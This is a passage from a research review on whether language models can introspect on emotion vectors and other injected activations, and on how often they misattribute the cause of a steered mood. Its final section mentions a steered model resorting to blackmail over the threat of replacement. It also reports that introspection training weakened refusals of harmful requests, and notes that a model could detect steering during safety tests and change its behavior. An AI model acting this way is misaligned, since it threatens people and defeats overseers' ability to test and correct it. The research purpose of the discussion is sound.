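The reasons models give can sometimes matter. When a model rejected a candidate and said that a fact was missing from the candidate's profile, Rastogi added that fact and tested whether the model changed its choice. In one set of tests, on three models, this led them to switch to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). In two other sets, the difference was not statistically significant. The equivalent test for moods is to rerun the steered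 conversation without the user's remark about going alone.

The adrenaline study is the least similar, although it also involves an injection. The actor, not the adrenaline, supposedly determined which emotion the students felt. A "gloomy" vector already specifies the emotion, so only its cause is missing. Sun and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologist James Russell that separates these steps. In this theory, a person first has a state with some degree of pleasantness and arousal, which becomes an emotion such as excitement when the person attributes it to a cause and labels it.

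An experiment closer to Schachter and Singer's design would steer only arousal. Sun and colleagues found a direction that made replies more intense, by up to 0.50 points on the same five-point scale, with almost no change in how pleasant they were. Researchers could add this vector during a joyful or irritating conversation, tell some models about the steering, mislead others, and ask each model what it felt and why. If the theory applied to models, the misled ones would report the emotion the conversation suggested and attribute it to the conversation, while the informed ones would attribute what they felt to the vector. The experiment would need an unsteered group because a model might pick up the conversation's mood without steering, as the students injected with salt water picked up the cheerful actor's mood.

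## How often the wrong cause is named, and how injection strength matters

Nobody appears to have measured how often a steered model names the wrong cause for a change in its mood. To find out, a researcher would need to steer a model with an emotion vector, ask it why its tone changed, and count the causes it names.

Each published experiment described so far covers only part of this question. When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude, it sometimes speculated about where a thought had come from, but Lindsey scored only whether it noticed and correctly named the thought. An informal experiment in a forum post, *i gave llms emotional damage*, includes 18 replies that Qwen2.5-7B wrote under various emotion vectors, but the author never asked the model to explain them.

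### Counting the answers

A researcher could sort the answers into six codes. The table shows an invented example of a model answering the question in 200 conversations like the one about Lisbon, all steered toward gloom.

| Code | Typical answer | Invented count |
|---|---|---|
| No change | "My tone is the same as before." | 120 |
| Conversation | "You said you were going alone." | 60 |
| Task | "Packing lists get dreary after a while." | 12 |
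| Trait | "I've always leaned toward the melancholy." | 6 |
| Internal intervention | "Something seems to be altering my processing." | 2 |
| Other | "I don't know why." | 0 |

If reruns without the vector show no gloom, then the conversation, the task and the model's temperament are all wrong answers, and the model misattributed its mood in 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 of 200 conversations (39%). It named no cause in 120 conversations. Of the 80 answers that did name one, 78 (97.5%) were wrong.

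A user who asks has a 39% chance of getting a false explanation, but when the model does give an explanation, it is false 97.5% of the time. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same model look fairly reliable or hopeless, so a paper should report all six counts. The 97.5% is based on only 80 answers, so its 95% interval is about 91% to 99%.

Some of the wrong answers might have appeared without any steering. Suppose the researcher asks the same question in 200 sham runs, and in 15% of them the model blames the conversation, the task or a trait for a change that never happened. Then:

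excess = 39% − 15% = 24 percentage points

Steering therefore added about 24 false explanations per hundred conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 32.

The sham runs contain no gloomy replies, so there is less to explain in them. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered copy that reads the steered model's transcripts would remove this difference.

"No change" can be a correct answer, because a weak vector may not change the tone. Raters who don't know which runs were steered and which were sham should judge the tone of each reply before anyone codes the explanations. If they see a clear shift but the model reports none, the model has failed to detect the change, but it hasn't misattributed it.

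Other answers are hard to code. "I don't know why" acknowledges the change in tone but gives no cause, so it shouldn't count as naming one. If an answer gives both the user's remark and the dullness of packing lists as causes, the researcher needs a rule for coding it, and should preferably write that rule before seeing the data. Even with clear definitions, coders will disagree, as Esakkiraja and colleagues' two AI judges did on about 30% of the reversed decisions.

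### Why the question invites a cause

The question "Why did your tone change?" presupposes that the tone changed. In a sham run, the model has to reject that premise to answer correctly, and supplying a reason is easier. Some of Wu's models accepted a false statement about their own choice up to a third of the time, so a sham rate of 15% is plausible, especially since a tone is harder to check against the transcript than a choice.

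Models will also describe the effects of an intervention that never took place. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Black and Bloom of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 40 steering vectors that the models could apply to themselves, with names such as "melancholic", "caffeine" and "lsd". In a placebo version, choosing a vector did nothing, but the models still frequently wrote as if they were intoxicated. They could tell from the names what to act out, whereas from a question about tone they can tell that something happened but not what to act out.

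Asking "Has your tone changed, and if so, why?" makes it easier for the model to say no. That would probably reduce false explanations in sham runs, but it would also make the experiment less like the Lisbon conversation, where the user has seen the change and asks about it. A study could use both wordings and report the results separately.

A model told about steering may name it as the cause only because the prompt mentioned it. Berg and Kaiser told OLMo-2-32B that an operator was applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what the adjustment did. In one conversation with positive steering, the model credited the adjustment with making its processing "finely tuned". It was right that an adjustment was active, but the same answer would be wrong in a sham run. A study that warns its models about steering therefore has to count "internal intervention" as a false explanation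 in the sham runs.

### Three points on the strength scale

How often a model names the wrong cause probably depends on how strongly it is steered. At some strength, which we can call the tone threshold, blinded readers begin to notice that the replies sound different. At the detection threshold, the model begins to report a change more often than in sham runs. At the coherence limit, its replies become too garbled or off topic to count as answers.

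Below the tone threshold, the mood doesn't change, so no explanation is needed. Misattribution is most likely between the tone threshold and the detection threshold, where a user can see the change but the model can only use the text to explain it. Above the detection threshold, the model has some evidence that the text can't account for. That evidence may not identify the source, so wrong explanations could become less common without disappearing. Beyond the coherence limit, the model can't give a usable explanation.

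This is a prediction, as no published study appears to have measured all three points for the same emotion vector in the same model. The order may also vary. For example, a model could conceivably detect a vector too weak to change its tone, and then there would be no range of strengths where misattribution is especially likely.

The forum post roughly shows the scale at which steering changes a reply's tone and the scale at which replies stop making sense. Its author added each vector at layers 8 to 20 and asked the model to comfort Alice, whose dog had died. At a scale of 0.2, all six replies were readable and most had a noticeably different tone. At 0.5, the happy reply was still fluent, but the angry one was threats and long strings of capital letters. At 1, all six were nonsense.

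The angry reply at strength 0.2 raged at the cancer that had killed the dog, although the prompt didn't mention an illness. If Alice had asked why the model was so angry, it could have blamed the cancer, which was already in the transcript. A steered model may therefore introduce a false cause for its mood before anyone asks about it. With the "disgust" vector at 0.2, the model cheerfully described the dog racing past the angels, and disgust appeared only at 0.5. So the tone can shift at one strength and reach the intended emotion only at a higher one. This evidence is anecdotal, since there was only one reply per setting.

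More systematic tests also show that tone changes with steering strength. Sun and colleagues report that the emotional tone of text from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B changed steadily as they steered further along their two emotional axes. In Ferrara's check of the pain vector, self-critical completions rose from 3 of 10 at ρ = 0.3 to all 10 at ρ = 0.9.

### Detection at low, medium and high strength

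Lindsey describes most clearly how detection changes with injection strength, though mostly for concepts other than emotions. When the injection was weak, Claude Opus 4.1 typically said that it detected no injected thought. It did best, and about equally well, when the concept vector was multiplied by 2 or 4, but it succeeded in only about a fifth of those trials.

At higher strengths, the injected concept dominated the reply. Injected with "vegetables", the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as though it ate them. Injected with "poetry", it described poetry as a living breath instead of answering the question. Even stronger injections often produced garbled text.

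These boundaries differed between concepts. Some concepts went undetected at strengths high enough for others, so Lindsey doesn't think weak injection explains every miss. The direction of the vector matters too. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up.

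Two of Lindsey's examples at strength 2 show how a model might reason about the source of a thought it has detected. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 described the thought as artificial because "there's no contextual reason for me to be thinking about star patterns". After an injection of "secrecy", it reported a pull toward hidden things but raised the possibility that this was "just my own reflection on the nature of the task itself".

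Secrecy, unlike constellations, fits a conversation about hidden injections, which may be why the model considered the task as a cause. We can't be sure that either reply describes how the model reached its answer. But if models do judge a thought's source by how well it fits the conversation, they could misattribute a mood even when the injection strength is well above the detection threshold.

### Judging strength without knowing the source

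A model can be sensitive to the strength of an injection without being able to identify its source. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, then swapped the strengths and asked again so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out.

The model did best at layer 3 with strengths of 3 and 7, where it was right 83% of the time. At the same layer, it was right 73% of the time with strengths of 2 and 6, and it did worse when the strengths were closer together, at 3 and 5.

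The model never had to work out the source of the change, because the prompt had already described it as an injected thought. A model with this ability might correctly tell the Lisbon user that its fifth reply was gloomier than its third, but still attribute the gloom in both to the remark about going alone.

Hahami and colleagues' yes-or-no test shows why accuracy that rises with injection strength isn't enough to establish a detection threshold. When they added the vector at the earliest layer, the model's adjusted accuracy rose from 59.5% at a strength of 1 to 97.3% at a strength of 5, but the rise reflected the general bias toward "yes" described earlier. The adjusted score also credits any movement toward "yes", even if "no" is still more likely. Without a vector, the model favored "no" by 3.96 points. The strongest vector moved it 3.19 points toward "yes", so on average the model would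 still have said "no". A detection curve needs control questions at every strength and should count the answers the model actually gives.

The full results of *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* show that the same coefficient can also affect self-reported emotions very differently. For coefficients from 1 to 80, the table shows at how many of the 88 layers the injected emotion ranked first when Qwen2.5 models selected their current emotion.

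| Injected emotion | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 23 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 16 | 23 | 24 | 28 | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Sadness | 0 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Fear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Disgust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Surprise | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Anger dipped, then ended higher than it started. It also ranked first at 20 layers with the weakest vector. The paper gives no figures for unsteered models, so some of them may have leaned toward "anger" even without steering. Happiness peaked at a coefficient of 20 and then declined. Fear stayed very low at every strength.

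The test used the probabilities the models gave to the emotion words, so a model could rank the right word first at a coefficient of 80 even if it could no longer write a sensible sentence. The active vector may also have directly raised the probability of the matching word. The table therefore can't show where detection begins for each emotion, but it does show that a strength chosen for anger could be far too low for fear. Researchers who used one strength for all emotions might mistake a difference in sensitivity for a difference in self-knowledge.

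### Why strengths don't carry over between papers

Papers define "strength" differently. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) divides the length of the added vector by the median length of the residual stream, while others use the vector's own length as the unit.

| Study | What the strength measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Length relative to the mean residual stream | 0.3, 1.5 |
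| Rubin and colleagues | Length relative to the median residual stream | 2, 4 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Length in the model's own units | 3, 7 |
| Lindsey | Multiple of the original vector | 2, 4 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Multiple of the original vector | 12, 30 |
| Berg and Kaiser | Share of the strongest usable dose | −0.5, 1 |

A strength of 4 can mean a vector four times as long as the residual stream or one that is tiny beside it. Even within a single study, Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the same coefficient affected two models differently. A coefficient of 12 reversed 49% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one benchmark, depending on the direction of steering, but only 11% to 21% of GLM-Z1-9B's. On the other benchmark, they used coefficients of up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B because its activations there were much larger.

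Dividing a vector's length by that of the residual stream makes injection strengths easier to compare, but not fully comparable. Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. With a vector four times the typical length of the residual stream, the model was right 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6. Guessing would give about 11%. An early version of the same model, tested at layer 0 with the same relative strength, did no better than guessing. The researchers warn that vectors of equal relative length may not disrupt a model equally at different stages of training.

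It would be more useful to define strength by what the vector does to the replies. Berg and Kaiser came close to this by setting a dose of 1 at the strongest injection that left each model's text coherent and detectably changed its emotional tone. For a study of explanations, a researcher could measure the tone threshold and the coherence limit first, and then place each strength ρ between them:

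s = (ρ − ρ_tone) / (ρ_limit − ρ_tone)

The value of s is 0 at the injection strength where readers begin to notice a new tone and 1 where the replies become incoherent. If those points were at ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 1.0 in one model, ρ = 0.6 would give s = 0.5. Another model might reach s = 0.5 at ρ = 0.1. Researchers could then compare how often the two models name a wrong cause when their replies are about equally affected, although the thresholds would still depend on the prompt, the emotion and the layer.

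### Models with no usable strength

Some models may detect an injected vector only at strengths that already make their answers incoherent, so no strength would make them both coherent and accurate. This is roughly what happened with Ferrara's pain vector. The models almost never named it at moderate strengths, and at the highest strength it made most of their answers unusable.

Hahami and colleagues' yes-or-no test found no detection threshold for Llama-3.1-8B across 40 combinations of layer and strength. The same model could compare two injections, however, so whether a usable strength exists depends partly on what the model is asked.

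In early versions of the UK AISI experiment, the models often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer operate the tool for clearing the effects. Tuning the strength carefully doesn't guarantee accuracy. For a separate test, Black and Bloom set each vector at the strength where models identified it best before their text began to degrade. They steered the models over a fixed exchange with a meaningless placeholder as the reply, so the models had no steered writing from which to infer the vector. They then removed the vector and asked the models to pick its description from ten options.

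Qwen3-32B gave the correct description an average probability of roughly a quarter, compared with about a tenth when Black and Bloom cleared the traces of steering from its memory of the exchange. Those traces added 18 percentage points for pleasant vectors and 12 for unpleasant ones, while for Qwen3-8B they added 14 and 5. If this holds for other models, gloom may be harder to recognize than cheerfulness even at the best available injection strength, and a gloomy model would be more likely to explain its mood by the conversation.

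A model's behavior can depend on the dose even when its reports don't. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared any steering from its next response. The model used it on about 21% of turns at half the full negative dose and 35% at the full dose, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4% to 5% for positive ones. In one conversation at the full negative dose, the model called the tool in the same turn that it wrote that its functionality "remains the same", which a coder looking only at its words would have recorded as "no change". The vector was active while the model decided, so it may have made the tool call more likely without the model registering a bad state.

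## What the errors show about a model's access to its own states

When the Lisbon model wrongly attributes its gloom to the user's remark about going alone, the mistake could have several causes, which the user can't tell apart from the answer alone. The vector's effect may never reach the computation that produces the explanation, or it may reach it and a later step may override it. The model may detect that it is gloomy but have nothing in its activations to show where the gloom came from. Or the question may prompt an explanation that the model would have given whatever its state.

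### Four explanations for one wrong answer

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No signal reaches the report | The steered model gives the same causes as an unsteered copy reading the same transcript, and no change to its later layers brings out a correct report |
| A later step suppresses the signal | A signal appears in the middle layers and fades near the output, and switching off the suppressing step brings out correct reports without many more false alarms |
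| The signal carries no source | The model names its mood correctly but gives the same kind of cause for injected moods as for moods the text produced |
| The question elicits a story | The model gives causes just as often in sham runs, and they change with the wording of the question while the vector stays the same |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A trained habit of denial could hide a signal that contains no information about its cause. Removing the habit would then lead the model to report that something feels off, but it still wouldn't identify the steering vector as the cause.

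A successful probe doesn't establish that a model has access to its own states, because a probe can decode information that the model never uses. Ferrara's probes could tell pain from sadness while the models reported nothing. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to find which of nine sentences they had altered in OLMo 3 32B. It was right 37.2% of the time when the network's weights were still random, compared with about 11% for guessing. Very early in training it reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. A network with random weights has learned nothing about itself, so the probe's success there shows only that the injection left a detectable trace. Better evidence comes from changing the computation between the injection and the answer, then checking whether the model reports correctly.

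### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for suppression with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's residual stream into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They had injected concepts into an earlier exchange at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Without background information, the model's output strongly favored "no" whether or not they had injected a concept. The logit lens, however, showed a difference between the two cases starting at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

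Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in two much larger models. When the models coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in sham runs, then fell near the output. Injection lowered this ratio for factual questions whose answer is no, so a general push toward "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

These results are good evidence that a denial can hide a signal, but weaker evidence that it hides self-knowledge. Training never required the middle layers to produce words, so a high probability of "yes" there isn't necessarily an answer that the model had and withheld. Some of the signal may just be uncertainty, because injection in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment also changed the model's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. When the prompt truthfully described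 the method, the largest such shift was 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection.

The wording of the question affects how accurately a model answers. When the researchers asked whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" instead of asking about an injection, the model's accuracy was 68% with no background document and 84% with a page of meaningless filler. They suggest that questions about tampering may trigger a trained denial that this question avoids. They also point out that the model could answer it from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing, without recognizing that anyone had intervened. A steered model might also do better when asked whether it is gloomy than when asked about its activations, but its answer wouldn't include a cause.

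Encouraging a model to say yes can also reduce its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% with no document to 37.9% after it read one arguing that models can introspect, largely because its false-alarm rate rose to 97%.

### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that could account for some of this suppression. The researchers used an approximation of the model that splits its computation into many separate features. In the late layers, they found "gate" features that push the answer toward "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to injected vectors and reduce the gates' activity. If that activity falls far enough, the model reports an injection.

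When the researchers returned the gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injected levels in runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore matter a lot for detection, but they aren't the whole mechanism.

This default comes from the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a snapshot from each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. When the researchers ran this kind of training themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points.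 When they trained on the better answers alone, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false alarm rate.

The default "no" hides weak signals, but it also makes a "yes" informative. Without it, Gemma answered "yes" just as often in sham runs as in steered runs. So the default was not just blocking correct answers that the model would otherwise have given.

The model's threshold for reporting an injected concept seems stricter than necessary. Removing a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

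Zou and colleagues found a similar division in the models' own attention heads, which they studied directly because an approximation may not match the real computation. In each of the three models that tried to locate an injection among ten positions, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model named any position, and one or two "router heads" affected which one it named. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the location. They also combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

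Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The largest component of the change that the gate heads read was only 8% to 22% bigger for the well-located concepts, but the heads picked it up 20% to 80% more strongly. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends partly on its size and partly on how well these heads can read it. This might help explain why models report some emotions more readily than others at the same strength, though Zou and colleagues didn't test emotions separately.

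### Lifting the block and finding the wrong source

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came closest to distinguishing suppressed reports from missing information about the source. They asked Gemma-3-27B what it saw in a blank image, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. When they asked about the injection before asking about the image, the model never reported one. After they added a direction that pushes it toward reporting injections, it reported them in 80% of trials and correctly named the concept, without claiming to see it, in 38.7%. It gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The concept had already been available to the model, but something had kept it out of the reports.

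The same direction had a different effect with an introduction adapted from Lindsey's. The model answered yes more often, in 39% of trials, but correctly identified the concept as a thought in only 2.7%. In 49%, it listed the concept as something visible in the image. Here, getting the model to answer yes more often didn't correct the source it gave. In a third version of the prompt, the direction mostly produced false alarms, with invented thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

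So the same model can suppress a report under one prompt and give the wrong source under another. A study of moods would need both tests, because either explanation could seem complete if only one prompt were used.

The cause the model names also depends on what the vector resembles. The researchers computed some vectors from the model's activations on pictures and added them where it processes the image. At one layer, Gemma reported seeing the object in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. Random vectors at the same layer led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, although at a higher strength. The model seems to treat a vector that resembles the effect of a picture as if a picture had produced it. By the same logic, a "gloomy" vector computed from sad stories should lead the model to name the user's remark as the cause.

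### What training can bring out

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. Before fine-tuning, none detected more than 8.1%.

This looks like strong evidence that the models contained the information but weren't using it. The base version of Gemma 2 9B already carried an injected vector predictably through its later layers, and training seems to have redirected this toward a "detected" signal. But training also taught the model which vectors to detect. It detected 64% to 96% of injections when the vectors pointed in a similar direction to those in its training, and at most 9% when they didn't, even if they represented the same concepts. Ferrara's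 trained reporters were similarly weak on unfamiliar emotions.

Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, the versions trained to detect injections gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This is partly because the originals often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent. A model that can report an injection can therefore still act on it. It also may not cite the injection when explaining what it did, since the training didn't require explanations.

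### Asking for a rating

In all these experiments, a researcher chose the state and induced it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) instead studied states that arise over a conversation. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with two readings from a probe for the same state, one taken over the model's preceding reply and the other just as it began to answer the question.

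The ratings barely tracked the model's state before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average. The reading from after the question explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose.

Asking the model about its feelings moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to an ordinary next message. Asking how long its last reply had been moved the reading just as far. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the words about to come. Any new question changes those words, so it may be misleading to say that asking about a feeling disturbs the feeling.

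Steering along a probe's direction changed the models' ratings of their own states as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings weren't specific. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and the models' ratings of themselves rose and fell with their ratings of the user almost as closely as with their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did no better at reporting the state before the question, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

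The reading taken after the question may partly measure the rating itself, because both come from the same computation.

### Questions without a stable answer

Some questions may not have an answer that a model could get right by looking inward. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) makes this argument about counterfactual questions, in which an unsteered model predicts what it would say if someone steered it toward, for example, joy. It contrasts two ways to produce a report R:

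grounded: R = g(H, C, D, ε)

prompt-bound: R = φ(C, D, label, η)

When a model names the steering applied to it, its report may be grounded in its hidden state or depend only on the conversation and any examples in the prompt, with some random noise in both cases. If the steering stays the same, a prompt-bound process can match every report of a grounded one without using the hidden state. Accuracy alone can't tell them apart, so an experimenter has to vary the hidden state and the prompt separately.

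In the paper's experiment, the prompt gave three models examples of answers written under the wrong emotion, such as anger when the question was about joy. All three models' predictions moved toward the wrong emotion, but the shift was small, at most about 14% of the distance between the two sets of steered answers. It nearly vanished when the prompt made clear which emotion the examples came from.

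A question about the model's present mood is different because the hidden state exists when the model answers. Reruns can establish the correct answer to "Why did your tone change?", but a request to rate "your mood" assumes a single state with a stable value. If the relevant activity changes from one word to the next, the rating could refer to any of several moments, and the question doesn't specify which.

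### How much self-knowledge to credit

Lindsey argues that models have some limited and unreliable functional introspective awareness. To count as introspection, a report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. It should also draw on an internal representation of the state as the model's own. The best evidence is that Claude sometimes named injected thoughts, though it usually failed, and that it used earlier activations to judge whether a planted word was its own, though this led it to claim a word it hadn't chosen.

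Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect something but deny that they detect what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice something going on in their minds and then guess what it is. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test with a numbered list is a partial counterexample, because a simple urge to write the injected word wouldn't lead a model to the right number. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the test shows only that the concept is still active, not that the model recognizes it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

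Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection, under which a report must depend on something that can't be recovered from the input and must come from a representation *about* the model's own states. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be reliable and would depend on the internal state, but nobody would call it introspection. By this standard, passing their three-way test wouldn't establish that a model monitors itself.

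Some apparent successes don't require access to internal states. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well or better.

Zou and colleagues disagree with part of this. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change and doesn't just translate it directly into an answer. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the same results. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers some common ground. It argues that accurate reports alone rarely establish introspection and that researchers need evidence about the process that produces them.

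None of these positions gives much reason to expect a model to identify the correct cause of its mood shift. Even Lindsey's, the most favorable to self-knowledge, doesn't establish that anything a model says beyond the name of a concept is accurate.

### Why a wrong cause proves little

A model may have access to its gloom even if it gives the wrong cause for it. People, too, can recognize a mood and mistake the cause. For example, someone who slept badly may snap at a colleague and blame the colleague's email, but still know that they are irritable.

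Suppose that a model with access to its gloom would blame the user's remark 90% of the time, because the remark is such a plausible cause, and that a model without access would do so 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how little a wrong answer tells us:

P(wrong cause | access) / P(wrong cause | no access) = 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95

If we thought access was as likely as not, the wrong cause should lower our estimate from 50% to about 49%.

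An irritable person can usually report being irritable, even if they are wrong about the cause. In Ferrara's experiments, the models mostly couldn't report their state when the transcript was the same with and without the steering vector. The case against self-access rests on these failures to detect and identify a state, and the models' errors about causes don't strengthen it.

If a model gives the same fluent reason for a mood shift whether or not that reason is true, its fluency is not evidence that the reason is correct.

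### From injected moods to ordinary ones

Injection could make models look either worse or better at self-report than they are. An injected vector may be harder for a model to read than an ordinary state because the model wasn't trained to handle it, so a failure to report the vector might not carry over to ordinary states. But an unnaturally large injection may trigger an anomaly detector that an ordinary mood never would. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the experiment highly artificial and leaves open whether the same mechanism supports other kinds of self-report.

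Outside the laboratory, a model that attributes a mood shift to the conversation is usually right, whether or not it has access to its own states. To test for such access using natural mood shifts, researchers therefore need cases where the obvious cause is sometimes the wrong one.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for answers rather than moods, separating cases where a user's suggestion influenced a model's answer from cases where it didn't. When the suggestion did influence the answer, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. The study used no activation steering, and the suggestion was visible in the model's input.

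The same paper describes a model trained to acknowledge such influences in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on influenced and uninfluenced answers) was 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50, the same as guessing, in its final answers. This resembles suppression, since the information reached the written reasoning but not the reply the user would read. Together with Martorell and Bianchi's ratings, this result suggests that poor self-reports aren't unique to injection, but it doesn't show how often models misattribute an ordinary mood.

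### Welfare assessment and oversight

Ferrara notes that welfare assessors and overseers increasingly use models' self-reports because they are easier to get than any other evidence of what is going on inside a model. Martorell and Bianchi cite Anthropic's published reports on its models as examples of welfare assessments that use numerical ratings of sentiment.

An assessor should give little weight to a model's statement that nothing is wrong unless the same model answers differently when something is wrong. Without its adapter, Ferrara's Qwen2.5-32B said that nothing had changed whether or not a pain vector was present, so that answer shouldn't change an assessor's estimate of the model's state. Reports of distress need similar caution. A model that says it is miserable because the user was cruel may only be describing the sort of thing that makes people miserable.

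An assessor also cannot simply replace the report with an emotion probe. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or the user. It argues that evidence for an emotion of the model's own would have to track the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what it learned from human descriptions of emotion. Reports and probes can still be useful together, particularly if assessors take a probe reading before asking the model about its state, and also ask it the same question about someone else. Even if the two agreed, that would not show whether the model feels anything.

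A false explanation is poor evidence that a model is lying. A model steered with the "desperate" vector might say that it resorted to blackmail because of the threat of replacement, and it may have had no information about the vector to conceal. Punishing such answers in training could teach it to give different ones. Overseers also can't assume that a sincere-sounding explanation is accurate, but they can test it by rerunning the episode without the cause the model named.

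Training models to report their states more readily can also weaken their refusal of harmful requests. After Rivera and Africa's training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of such requests, up from 1%, even without steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends checking for such side effects and, in safety-critical settings, treating a model's report of an intervention only as a supplementary signal.

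Safety researchers also use steering to test how models behave, often assuming that the models can't detect it. Rivera and Africa's results show that this assumption can be wrong. A trained model could notice the vector during a safety test and change its behavior in response, even if it would later give a different reason for the change.
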